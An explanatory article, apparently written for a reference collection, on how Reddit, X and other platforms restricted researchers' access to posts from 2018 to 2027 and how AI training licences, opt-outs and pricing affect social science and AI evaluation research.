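# The closure of social media data and its effect on research into AI and human norms

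## How researchers came to depend on social media data

Social media data are the posts, comments, votes and timestamps that people leave on platforms such as Reddit, Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). Social scientists have used them since the late 2000s to study how people argue and what they expect of one another. More recently, computer scientists have used them to check whether AI models judge human situations the way humans do. Nearly all of this work depended on access that the platforms gave voluntarily and often for free. Since 2023, several platforms have ended that access, started charging for it or limited it to approved applicants, partly because AI companies now pay for the same text.

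### What a researcher receives

Most researchers collected the data through an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data from a platform in structured form. A program that requests a Reddit post through the API receives it as a set of labelled fields rather than as the web page a browser would display. The directory API Evangelist lists the request as one line, the command GET followed by /comments/ and the post's identifier. The program also sends a token that identifies its user.

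The returned data looks roughly like the table below. The sample values come from *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which uses them to explain each field. The field names also appear in *JSON*, a documentation page in Reddit's public code repository.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| title | "What did you think of the ending of Rogue One?" | The post's headline |
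| selftext | free text | The body of the post |
| score | 5 | Upvotes minus downvotes |
| created_utc | 1483228803 | Time of posting, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, just after midnight UTC on 1 January 2017) |
| num_comments | 7 | Number of comments |
| replies | a nested list | The answers to a comment, each with its own text, score, time and replies |

Each comment includes the identifier of the post or comment it replies to, so a program can rebuild the whole conversation. For a long thread, Reddit sends some comments in full and only the identifiers of the rest, and the program has to request those separately. The field showing who removed a comment is empty unless the person requesting the data moderates that community.

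Researchers can also collect the same text without an API by scraping, in which a program downloads the pages that human readers see and extracts the text. A scraper breaks when the site's design changes, and the platform may block scraping or forbid it in its terms of service. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) predicted that scientists would scrape more as official channels closed, and that legal and ethical problems would increase as a result.

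Researchers who use a bulk archive don't have to collect the data themselves. Pushshift, described in a 2020 paper by Jason Baumgartner and colleagues, had collected Reddit data since 2015 and released it as monthly files. These contained about 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from nearly 2.9 million communities, covering June 2005 to April 2019. More than 100 peer-reviewed publications had used Pushshift by late 2019. Anyone who has downloaded a file keeps it, whatever Reddit or the original poster does later. This helps researchers study removed comments, but it can also preserve comments that people wanted deleted.

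Platforms also provide licensed feeds under data licences, which are contracts that set the price and permitted uses. Such contracts predate the AI boom. In *After the 'APIcalypse'*, the media scholar Axel Bruns describes how the company Texifter sold historical Twitter data to academics under licence until Twitter declined to renew the licence and the service closed in September 2018.

Researchers can get the same post through an API, a licence, scraping or an archive, but these routes differ in who can cut them off. An API or a licence works only while the platform keeps granting access, and scraping works until the platform finds a way to block it. An archive remains usable once people hold copies, but it stops growing without new collection.

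### Norms in use, and disputes with verdicts attached

A community norm is a standard of behaviour, written or not, that members hold one another to. Reddit's record shows people voting a comment down, telling a newcomer off or defending someone the others have turned on, whereas surveys about norms record what people think they do. Researchers can also compare Reddit's communities, called subreddits (written r/name), because each has its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators but runs on the same software. Baumgartner and colleagues list studies of how similar norms and rules are across communities, whether users find moderation fair, and what happens elsewhere on Reddit after the company bans an offensive group.

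Social media data covers only people who post, a bias that collecting more data does not remove. In a September 2026 keynote, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that what researchers know about platforms mostly concerns a highly active and visible part of their users (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Much Twitter research studied hashtags and keywords because those were easy to collect.

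Some subreddits offered a rarer kind of data for testing AI, with many thousands of real disputes that volunteers had already labelled with human answers. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe their own quarrels and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. On r/ChangeMyView, people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. These answers reflect only the verdict of that community, so a model that disagrees with them has not necessarily made a moral error.

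Such tests become less reliable over time because newer models may have been trained on the posts they use. Suppose a post from March 2022 describes a guest who left a wedding early, and the commenters sided with the guest. A researcher gives the post to a model with a training cut-off in 2025, meaning that its training data include nothing later. The model's answer also favours the guest. The model may have produced that answer from the details of the case, or its training data may have included the post and the verdict together. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, which makes the model's score an unreliable measure of ability. The remedy is a held-out test, made of items absent from the training data. A post written after the cut-off qualifies, as long as the model cannot search the web during the test.

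But the next model has a later training cut-off, so last year's held-out posts may be in its training data. Testers therefore need a continuing supply of new disputes, which a finished archive cannot provide. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a Pushshift collection whose original version runs from June 2006 to December 2022. That range is ample for studying the pandemic's first years, but the collection cannot serve as a held-out test for a model trained on text from 2025.

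### From open APIs to access by law

*Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides the history of access to social media data into four overlapping periods. Before about 2010, platforms offered few ways to collect data with software. In the second period, they voluntarily provided APIs. A "post-API age" began in 2018, followed by the present "post-post-API age", in which European law compels some platforms to give researchers access.

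When platforms shared data voluntarily, researchers could collect a great deal of it. An Australian project followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Australian Twitter accounts. During the 2016 US election, researchers collecting comments from a candidate's Facebook page could get the text, the time and a screen name, according to an account in the Columbia Journalism Review. Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* records that when the Danish researcher Anja Bechmann later asked colleagues for published work that had relied on API data, she had a long list within hours. But access was always at the platforms' discretion, and as early as 2011 Twitter had forced a popular service for collecting and sharing tweets to close.

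The Cambridge Analytica scandal ended the period of open access to Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality-test app that gathered data about Facebook users, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted political advertising. The Guardian published its investigation on 17 March 2018. On 4 April, Facebook's chief technology officer published *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018), which put the number of people affected at up to 87 million and announced restrictions, many of them effective immediately. Until that day, any app could read the posts and comments on any public Page. Afterwards, apps needed Facebook's approval to do so. Apps also lost access to the member lists of groups and the guest lists of events. Netvizz, a widely used academic tool for collecting Facebook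 data, failed the new review for reasons Facebook did not clarify.

Whether the scandal was the reason for the restrictions or a pretext is still disputed. *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (Bruns, 2026) calls it a convenient excuse. Joanne Hinds, a co-author of a 2023 paper on APIs and open science, told the University of Bath that restrictions can be well intentioned and necessary, citing the response to Cambridge Analytica as an example. Each view is right about different restrictions. Closing the member lists protected people who had never given consent. The rule on Pages is harder to connect to the scandal, since Kogan's data came from an app that people logged into, while Pages were public. Schroepfer's stated reason was that apps had been able to access more data than they needed.

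Reddit kept its data open after other platforms had restricted theirs. In 2020, Baumgartner and colleagues listed it with Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub among the sites that still offered open APIs and data dumps. Researchers probably came to depend on Reddit partly because of this access.

The closures spread from 2023. Twitter ended free access, Reddit restricted its API, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Over the same years, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to require the largest platforms to give data to qualifying researchers. To learn how the new arrangement worked, Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. Respondents reported 116 applications for access across all platforms, including 21 to CrowdTangle and 21 to TikTok. Platforms had accepted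 30, none of them for TikTok data, and denied 22. The other 64 had no recorded decision.

The respondents were volunteers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are not reliable estimates of approval rates. The interviews are more informative because they show where the process fails. Companies wanted a separate application for each research question, which doesn't suit large laboratories. One researcher who gained access to TikTok's API checked its results by hand against a politician's profile. The profile showed 12 videos for a month, but the API returned 10, then 9 when the researcher repeated the query.

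### How AI training changed the bargain

Researchers' access to platform data was informal at first. Platforms built APIs mainly so that other companies would make products that attracted users, and research was a side benefit that cost them little. In the early years, research also helped Twitter, because scholarly interest countered the criticism that the site was pointless babble.

Large language models made the posts commercially valuable, because the models perform better when they are larger and learn from more text. Platforms held years of conversation that users had written without pay. Once a company can sell licences to that text, every free copy competes with the product. Reddit's plans closely fit this logic. It will end its public API in March 2027 but keep its existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Weller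 noted a similar tension in the DSA negotiations, where platforms argued that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers while regularly selling the same data to customers.

Money is only part of the explanation. Platforms also have difficulty telling researchers from AI companies, because both want much the same data, namely large numbers of posts, going back years, in a form that a program can read. On the open web, a site can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, or crawlers, which pages they may fetch. The file addresses crawlers by name and relies on their operators to comply. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file cannot establish whether a visitor using the name of OpenAI's crawler really is that crawler.

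An API gives a platform more control over access, since the platform knows who holds each key and can make that person sign an agreement. But it cannot control copies of the data. Researchers publish their datasets so that others can check the results, and AI companies can download them too. A platform can prevent this by keeping the data inside a computing environment that it supervises, as Meta does, though one researcher interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues called the result "barely usable". It is cheaper to close general access and sell the data to those who can pay. *From Patent Expiry to Business Pathways* (2026) warns that such restrictions favour large firms over universities, journalists and public agencies.

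The best-known measurement of the wider reaction covers websites in general. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the sources of AI training data. It examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the team drew 10,000 more at random. The team used the Internet Archive's stored copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

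In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers studied. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, led by news sites, forums and social media. Terms of service restricted far more of the text (45% of C4, for instance), but most crawlers ignore them.

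The headline figures overstate the loss to research, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only OpenAI. Sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources. Sites that barred Common Crawl, the free web archive from which all three collections derive, held 13.3%, and sites that barred the Internet Archive held 3.2%. Even so, Longpre and colleagues saw academic users as secondary victims, because some sites barred every crawler to avoid listing the AI companies one by one, and others barred the archives so that AI companies could not get the text there.

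Later counts use different units, so they do not extend the 2024 series. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found OpenAI's training crawler fully barred on 10.6% of the million most visited websites and on 25.2% of the top thousand. Common Crawl's crawler was barred on 9.5% of the million. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries in October 2026, not just popular ones. The share opting out of AI training ranged from only 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, one shop-hosting company had set most of those opt-outs by default. Refusal is concentrated among the most visited sites, which include the large platforms.

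Opt-outs may affect AI companies less than researchers. At a workshop of the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, at least one AI company seemed fairly unconcerned about them, reasoning that plenty of text remained. Researchers studying a particular community cannot substitute text from elsewhere. The archives are also becoming less representative as sites withdraw. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites with a random sample from the national registry and found that relying on the list misses about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that bar the archive's crawler rarely appear in it.

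## Reddit: from an open API to paid licences and closure in March 2027

Reddit took almost four years to close its API. It began charging for heavy use in 2023, began requiring approval for any use in 2025, and announced in September 2026 when the API would close. At each stage it also promised to support researchers, and it partly kept that promise for a while.

### The 2023 prices and the protest

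On 18 April 2023, Reddit announced a "premium access point" to its API for customers who needed higher usage limits or broader rights to use the data. The announcement did not include a price. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said that conversations on the site were extremely valuable to the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit wanted to stop large technology companies from taking these conversations for free.

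From July, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 calls (requests to the API). *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025), an audit of researchers' access to X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, put the cost at about $12,000 a year for a project making 50 million calls. Few academics probably needed to pay that, because the audit also records a free tier of 100 requests a minute, which would allow a program running continuously to make more than 52 million calls a year. Reddit had also promised to keep access free for researchers.

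The largest bills went to developers of third-party apps for reading Reddit. According to Michigan Public (2023), Huffman said that about 90% of third-party apps would still pay nothing, but the most popular ones would be charged. Volunteer moderators depended on some of those apps for moderation tools and accessibility aids that the official app lacked. In the week of 12 June, nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active subreddits went private in protest. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 4,000 were still private that Friday, including r/music and r/videos, which have tens of millions of subscribers. In remarks that Fortune (2023) published the next day, Huffman said nothing would change "because we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on". Reddit was then cutting 5% of its staff and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

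### Pushshift closes to researchers

The loss of the Pushshift archive probably mattered more to academics than the price. Reddit withdrew Pushshift's access to new data in May 2023, before the new prices began.

The official API was a poor substitute for Pushshift. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found the API free for research, stable and well structured. But it had no date filter, and the number of posts the laboratory could retrieve changed when it repeated a search with a different sort order. A researcher who wanted every post about weddings on r/AmItheAsshole in 2019 could have searched Pushshift's archive for them, whereas the API returns a partial list whose gaps the researcher cannot measure. NetLab UFRJ rated Reddit's data transparency "Negligible", mainly for this reason.

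Pushshift still operates, but only for Reddit moderators. Moderators apply through the subreddit r/pushshiftrequest and hear within a week whether Reddit has approved the request. Anyone else who tries to log in gets an error message. Pushshift tells approved moderators that they can search the full dataset they had before. It still describes its purpose as archiving social media data for research.

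The Pushshift files that researchers still hold differ in which communities they cover. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* used a collection that originally covered the top 20,000 subreddits, and a later version covers 40,000. Pushshift's 2020 release covered nearly 2.9 million. Most of what people usually study comes from the larger communities, but the reduced collection would offer little to anyone studying how norms form in small or failed ones.

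### From registration to approval

In May 2024, two months after its shares began trading, Reddit published a Public Content Policy governing the use of its users' posts. Social Media Today judged that the policy would help Reddit make money from its data and fight unlicensed use. Reddit also promised researchers continued access and opened a subreddit for them, r/reddit4researchers.

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Huffman with concerns about the promise. She accepted that the 2023 changes had been aimed at AI companies, but wrote that they had also limited researchers' access and affected many tools, projects and archives. She asked which data Americans could obtain, who had to approve a request and whether applicants needed a university post. She also asked Reddit to give US researchers at least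 the access that EU law required of the largest platforms, which did not then include Reddit.

Until late 2025, a developer could get an API key just by creating a Reddit account and registering an application. In early November 2025 Reddit introduced the Responsible Builder Policy, which requires developers to get approval before using the API. It changed its help pages to match, according to Molehill, a blog about automation tools. Reddit can now refuse a project before releasing any data to it, and a student with a small project has to wait for approval, as a company does.

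One informal way to collect Reddit data worked for a little longer. Adding ".json" to a page's address returned its contents as structured data, without a key or login. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) relied on this method. The study ruled out X after four ways of getting posts failed, and Hacker News, a technology forum, because most searches there led to threads about AI careers. That left Reddit as the only source, chosen partly because its JSON access worked without authentication.

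Reddit ended anonymous .json access in May 2026, and programs that try it now get a 403 error, which means the server refuses the request. Tech for Dev, a developers' site, describes the change as a way to enforce the rule that anyone who wants the data must license it. Reddit had already blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in August 2025 over AI scraping, and that October it sued the AI company Perplexity and three scraping firms.

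### The schedule for closing the API

In August 2026, Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty* that Reddit planned to retire its public API. But that month a Reddit administrator told developers that the company would "continue to support limited public API access" while it gradually restricted new requests. The administrator also wrote of the changes, "It honestly won't happen this year."

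On 30 September Reddit published a timetable for closing its public Data API. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the dates, and Reddit's October changelog, reproduced in *Reddit Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026), confirms the main steps.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end |
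| 30 November 2026 | Registration closes for payments to developers who move their apps |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts removing access from apps and users that have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 | All remaining public API access ends |

Partners with written agreements are exempt. Reddit has not named a day in March. It is also unclear who will lose access in January. TechCrunch reported that every unregistered developer would lose it after the 12th, but Reddit's wording exempts those who have answered its messages. Rijo points out that this difference matters to anyone still negotiating.

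Reddit's RSS feeds, which ended in November, let programs check the site for new items without logging in. Moderators who used the feeds for alerts can switch to an app that sends alerts to the chat services Discord or Slack, but other users have no replacement.

Reddit wants developers to move to its Developer Platform, Devvit. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered by the end of September, and that Reddit is paying $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund. Devvit suits moderation bots, which work inside the communities that install them, much better than it suits research. A study comparing the rules of several thousand subreddits needs their text in one place, and researchers using a Devvit app would have to persuade several thousand teams of moderators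 to install it.

Reddit next plans to restrict access to its ordinary web pages. On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience", after two decades in which people could read almost all of it without an account. Reddit will run the first tests in selected countries outside the US. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* that about 60% of Reddit's daily visitors in the second quarter were logged out (77.7 million of 130.3 million). Huffman has not said exactly which pages will stay open.

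A login requirement would affect researchers who never used the API, including those who read threads by hand or check a quotation against its source. They could create accounts, but they would then be bound by Reddit's user agreement, and Reddit could suspend their accounts if they collected pages with a program.

### What the licences bring in

Google and OpenAI each signed a data licence with Reddit in 2024. The companies did not publish their terms, but press reports put Google's payments at about $60 million a year, and estimates put OpenAI's at up to about $70 million.

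Reddit's accounts allow a rough check of the licence estimates because they include licence income in "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. Other revenue was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% on the year before, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). In the second quarter it was $43 million. Two licences worth a combined $130 million a year would bring in $32.5 million a quarter, so the estimates are at least compatible with the accounts.

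Advertising brought in $847 million of the quarter's $895 million, so licences made up about 5% of revenue at most, although they probably cost little to serve once the data feed exists. They may matter partly because of Reddit's bargaining with Google, which sends it visitors through search but also shows AI summaries that can make those visits unnecessary. Reddit warned in October that falling search traffic could cut its daily visitors by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Constantin reports that in July Reddit had considered cutting Google off from its content. eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* found investors worried about the dispute despite strong results. While it negotiates with Google, Reddit has good reason to prevent Google, and everyone else, from getting its posts without a licence.

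A company willing to pay for a licence may still not get one. GummySearch, a subscription tool for searching Reddit, could not reach a licensing agreement with Reddit and stopped taking new customers at the end of November 2025. GummySearch does not explain why the talks failed, so its closure could be due to the price, the terms or Reddit's own plans for similar products.

### Reddit's reasons

Huffman argued in 2023 that supporting heavy users of the API was too expensive. This is a convincing reason for charging them, because an app with millions of users sends many requests and shows little or none of Reddit's advertising, while Reddit pays for the servers. Reddit also aimed the fee at heavy users and did not charge most developers. But the cost of heavy use cannot explain why Reddit is now closing a free tier that it had already capped at 100 requests a minute.

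Scraping is a better explanation for the restrictions of 2026, at least for the routes that needed no login. Reddit cannot hold an anonymous visitor to any terms. Huffman says that "the vast majority of unauthorized access" happens through logged-out pages, but gives no figures. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026), doubted this explanation for RSS. Reddit had been limiting the rate of RSS requests since June, and Johnson asked why it didn't tighten the limits if they were too loose. Reddit could reasonably reply that a scraper can spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses and stay under the limit at each one. A tighter limit would then mainly inconvenience people with ordinary feed readers.

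The same argument is weaker for the API, because its users identify themselves and Reddit has been able to approve or refuse each one since November 2025. If Huffman is right that most scraping happens on logged-out pages, closing the API removes the route that Reddit controlled most and that accounted for less of the scraping. Reddit might answer that scrapers will turn to the API once the pages are closed, or that approved users can pass on what they collect. Both risks are real, but they would also be reasons for stricter vetting.

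Reddit's best privacy argument is that deleted posts survive in downloaded archives such as Pushshift's, whereas a supervised system can remove a post for every user at once. Researchers who care about consent ought to accept this argument even when it means losing data. It is somewhat inconsistent with Reddit's decision to let moderators keep searching Pushshift, though moderators are a smaller group with a practical need to see users' past posts.

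Burnat and Davidson call platforms' privacy arguments "rhetorical shields" because commercial partners get more data than academics do. Huffman replies that a licence lets Reddit decide what a buyer may do with the data and how the buyer presents them. This partly answers the criticism, since a contract can protect users in a way that an open archive cannot. But Burnat and Davidson note that universities sign binding agreements too, so the need for a contract does not by itself explain why companies should get more data.

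The audit's other evidence about motive is weaker. It pairs each restriction with an AI product the same platform launched at about the same time. Reddit's new prices, for example, came less than two months after some AI-powered features. But platforms launched AI features so often in these years that almost any policy change would have come soon after one.

Huffman has been open about the commercial motive. In October 2026 he listed the benefits of requiring logins as a better user experience, a better advertising business, closer agreement with safety regulations and more protection for Reddit's data. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, lists better ad targeting as one purpose of the tests. People who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so advertising would be a sufficient reason for the login plan even if nobody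 scraped the site. Nick Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, adds that Reddit will not compensate the users whose contributions it is protecting.

The exemption in the 2027 schedule is the strongest sign of Reddit's current priorities. Access will depend on having an agreement with the company, whatever the purpose and however little data the user takes. But commercial motives alone do not easily explain Reddit's earlier decisions. It kept a free tier for more than three years after it started charging, and it set up a programme for academics that brings in no obvious revenue. Reddit was probably willing to support research as long as this did not weaken its control of the data, and wanted stricter control as the data gained value.

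### What academics can still get

Reddit is building the programme, called Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways of analysing data without handing over copies. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes a plan for researchers to run their analyses in a secure environment, for non-commercial purposes only. Lofgren called the partnership promising in a letter of August 2024.

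A later progress report, OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, says that the trial programme had admitted "dozens of researchers". Their research topics included conversation between political opponents, health information, recruitment for clinical trials, the detection of AI-generated text and the health of online communities. The last comes closest to research on norms, and the list does not include testing AI models against human judgements. The participants quoted in the report are pleased with the balance between privacy and access, but OpenMined is unlikely to quote unhappy participants in its own progress report. OpenMined was also planning an external review board from the research community to decide on applications.

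Burnat and Davidson are less positive about the access that Reddit offered up to the end of 2024. Applicants needed the backing of an institution, which can exclude independent researchers and campaign groups. Reddit limited the number of queries and the size of the results, and reportedly supplied only part of the historical record. Some researchers reported conditions on publication, though Burnat and Davidson could not confirm that these applied to everyone. About 34% of the application outcomes made public in 2023 and 2024 were approvals, and Reddit mostly rejected the others over "scope concerns". Burnat and Davidson warn that this sample is incomplete and non-random, so Reddit's true approval rate could be well above or below that figure.

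Researchers who get the data also face limits on what they can publish. Reddit's developer pages, quoted in *PETLP* (2025), allow academic use provided researchers do not redistribute the data or "models trained using Reddit data". Researchers must credit Reddit and anonymise what they publish, and *PETLP* adds that they must give notice before publication. Under these terms, a laboratory could train a model to predict the verdicts of r/AmItheAsshole and report how well it performed, but other laboratories could not obtain the model to check the result. The public can, however, use models that Google and OpenAI built with licensed Reddit text.

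*Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) drew on two billion crawled posts but could share none of them. Instead, it published its labels in one of Google's code repositories, with links to the posts in place of their text. This respects deletion, because a reader who follows a link to a deleted post finds nothing. But each deletion also shrinks the dataset slightly, so two teams that download it a year apart will test on different data. The study suggested that anyone wishing to rebuild its data consider Reddit's API or Pushshift, but Pushshift had already closed to researchers, and the API will close to them in March 2027.

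Ordinary academic use of the API continued through most of 2026, however. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) used PRAW, a free software library, to collect posts in June from ten subreddits about mental health and ten general ones. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined Reddit Answers, the company's AI search tool, which answers questions by summarising what users have written. The study took posts, comments and scores from the official API but submitted its queries through the tool's public page, because Reddit offers no research interface for the answers. After March 2027, an outsider repeating that audit would need permission from Reddit, the company being audited, to obtain the posts through the API.

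Rijo lists academics, moderators, AI assistants and companies that monitor public opinion among the groups the closure affects. Academics already in Reddit for Researchers presumably have written agreements and will keep their access. Others will have to join the programme, fit their work into a Devvit app or buy a licence, unless EU law gives them a separate route. The programme had dozens of members in its trial phase and would have to grow a great deal to replace the API, which a graduate student working alone could previously register to use and begin using the same day.

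Even full membership may not be enough to run a held-out test. To test a commercial model, the researcher has to send each new post to the company that operates the model, but a secure environment is designed to stop posts from leaving. Reddit would have to permit the transfer, or host the model inside the environment, before anyone could use next year's disputes to test the models released that year.

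## X: the end of free academic access and its measured effect

Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023, ended free academic access to its data that year. Researchers have since had time to look for the effects in published papers as well as in their own cancelled projects. X has also sued a group that studied it, and many researchers say they fear being sued too.

### What Twitter gave away

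The academic API let approved researchers search the full archive of past tweets for free. They could collect about 10 million tweets a month, The Japan Times reported in November 2023. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the API with a wide variety of search terms and found that it could return almost complete results. Completeness matters for research on norms because, for example, a researcher can't show that users rebuke one another more often without a reliable count of the rebukes and of the conversations in which they could have appeared.

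Deleted tweets were the main gap, because the API returned only tweets that still existed on the day of collection. *This Sample* argues that this had an advantage, because a team that collected tweets afresh for each study could follow Twitter's rules on deletion more easily than one that kept its own archive.

Twitter told researchers in February 2023 that free access would end. Fortune (2023) attributed the change to the company's need for revenue and Musk's claim that scammers had abused the API. That claim has little bearing on academics, because Twitter had vetted API applicants since 2018 (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *RIP Twitter API*, calls the new enterprise price of $42,000 a month "an essential death knell for researcher use".

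Twitter also offered cheaper plans, but these supplied far less data. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) lists the plans available in 2023 and 2024. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), X later raised the price of the Basic plan to $200, and in April 2026 it replaced the fixed plans with a charge for each post.

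| Plan | Monthly price | Posts per month | Cost per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (until 2023) | Free | About 10 million | Free |
| Basic (2023) | $100 | 10,000 | $10 |
| Pro (2023) | $5,000 | 1 million | $5 |
| Enterprise (2023) | $42,000 | Set by contract | Varied |
| Pay-per-use (2026) | No fixed fee | Up to 3 million | $5 |

Some researchers lost access in the middle of a project. *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset* covers Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its creators had so many tweets to collect in October 2022 that they left the reposts for later, and they were still collecting them when their access ended on 24 July 2023. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using a data field that named the application used to post each tweet. The researchers lost both the field and their free access during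 data collection.

Grants made it harder for researchers to adapt. Unver, a researcher who studies political violence, told Research Professional News that the changes had affected two of his programmes, one funded by the EU and the other by a Turkish government grant. He said that a team on a three-year grant has no budget for an unforeseen charge and cannot ask for more money.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets. Researchers who hold the old Pushshift files can keep studying Reddit's past, but a laboratory that collected tweets under a contract with Twitter may have to consider whether the contract still binds it.

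### What a dataset costs now

In July 2026, X listed prices of $0.005 per post and $0.010 per user profile. Xpoz (2026), which sells a rival data service, found the prices for reading data unchanged in October.

Suppose a team wants to study how people on X rebuke one another, using 5 million replies from 500,000 accounts. The data would cost $30,000, with $25,000 for the replies and $5,000 for the profiles. Collecting it would take two billing months, because X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month. Under the academic API, the replies would have used half of one month's free allowance.

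Keeping the dataset up to date adds to the cost. X requires its customers to make reasonable efforts to remove posts that users have deleted. If the team checks for deletions by requesting every reply again, it has to pay again for those that still exist, because X waives the charge only for repeat requests on the same day, according to its *How billing works* page. Each full check would cost almost $25,000. *This Sample* favoured collecting tweets again for every study, which is now the most expensive way to work.

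The larger studies of the past would be impractical on this plan. Smith and colleagues cite a 2016 paper that used 275 million tweets. At today's price, those tweets would cost about $1.4 million, and collecting them under the monthly limit would take more than seven years. A team that needs this much data has to negotiate an enterprise contract. X's *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans* lists access to the full stream of posts but no price.

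But small studies have become cheaper since 2023. A student who needs 10,000 posts now pays $50, half the price of the original Basic plan, and can search the full archive.

X's terms make its price list a less reliable guide for researchers. The developer agreement describes the pay-per-use plan as suitable for hobbyists, prototypes, early-stage products and apps with few users. It doesn't mention research there, although it elsewhere includes research among the services that customers may build. X can suspend any customer it thinks has gone beyond the plan's purpose and tell them to apply for an enterprise contract. The agreement also treats aggregate figures, such as the number of active accounts, as confidential and limits them to internal use. A researcher who published an independent estimate of X's active users from API data might therefore breach the agreement.

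### Who may train on the posts

According to iAfrica, X changed its privacy policy in 2023 to allow AI training on public posts, and loosened its restrictions on other companies in October 2024. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X. On 4 June X barred developers from using its posts or its API to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model", the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, thought X probably wanted to keep the competitive value of the posts for itself and might later sell exclusive rights to partners.

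xAI can still train its chatbot, Grok, on the public posts that X denies to its rivals. X thus has a different interest from Reddit, which sells its users' text to Google and OpenAI. The API's price list even promotes xAI's products. Customers who spend at least $1,000 in a billing month get 20% back as credit for xAI's models, so the team with the $30,000 dataset could receive $6,000 in credit.

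The ban could also affect academics who have no plans to build a chatbot. Researchers often make a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as "harassment" and "not harassment", by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model. Doing this with X posts appears to breach the agreement, even if the classifier is only for research. The ban does not cover testing a finished model, because testing involves no training. But the agreement also forbids giving posts to third parties without permission, so a held-out test of a commercial model could face the same obstacle as one built inside Reddit's secure environment.

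X has separate terms for researchers who obtain data under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission has fined X partly over researchers' access to data, and researchers have sued X in Berlin to obtain data.

### What researchers reported

In 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers and journalists who defend the right to study technology's effects on society, surveyed researchers affected by the changes. It received 167 responses, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). More than 100 of the respondents' projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms.

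Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who worked on the survey, gave the example of Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts. It could not work without the API, though Musk himself had cited it when discussing how many accounts were bots. Lukito also said that researchers who paid for the new plans got too few posts to draw general conclusions about hate speech. Others told The Japan Times that they could no longer trace false information during events such as the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

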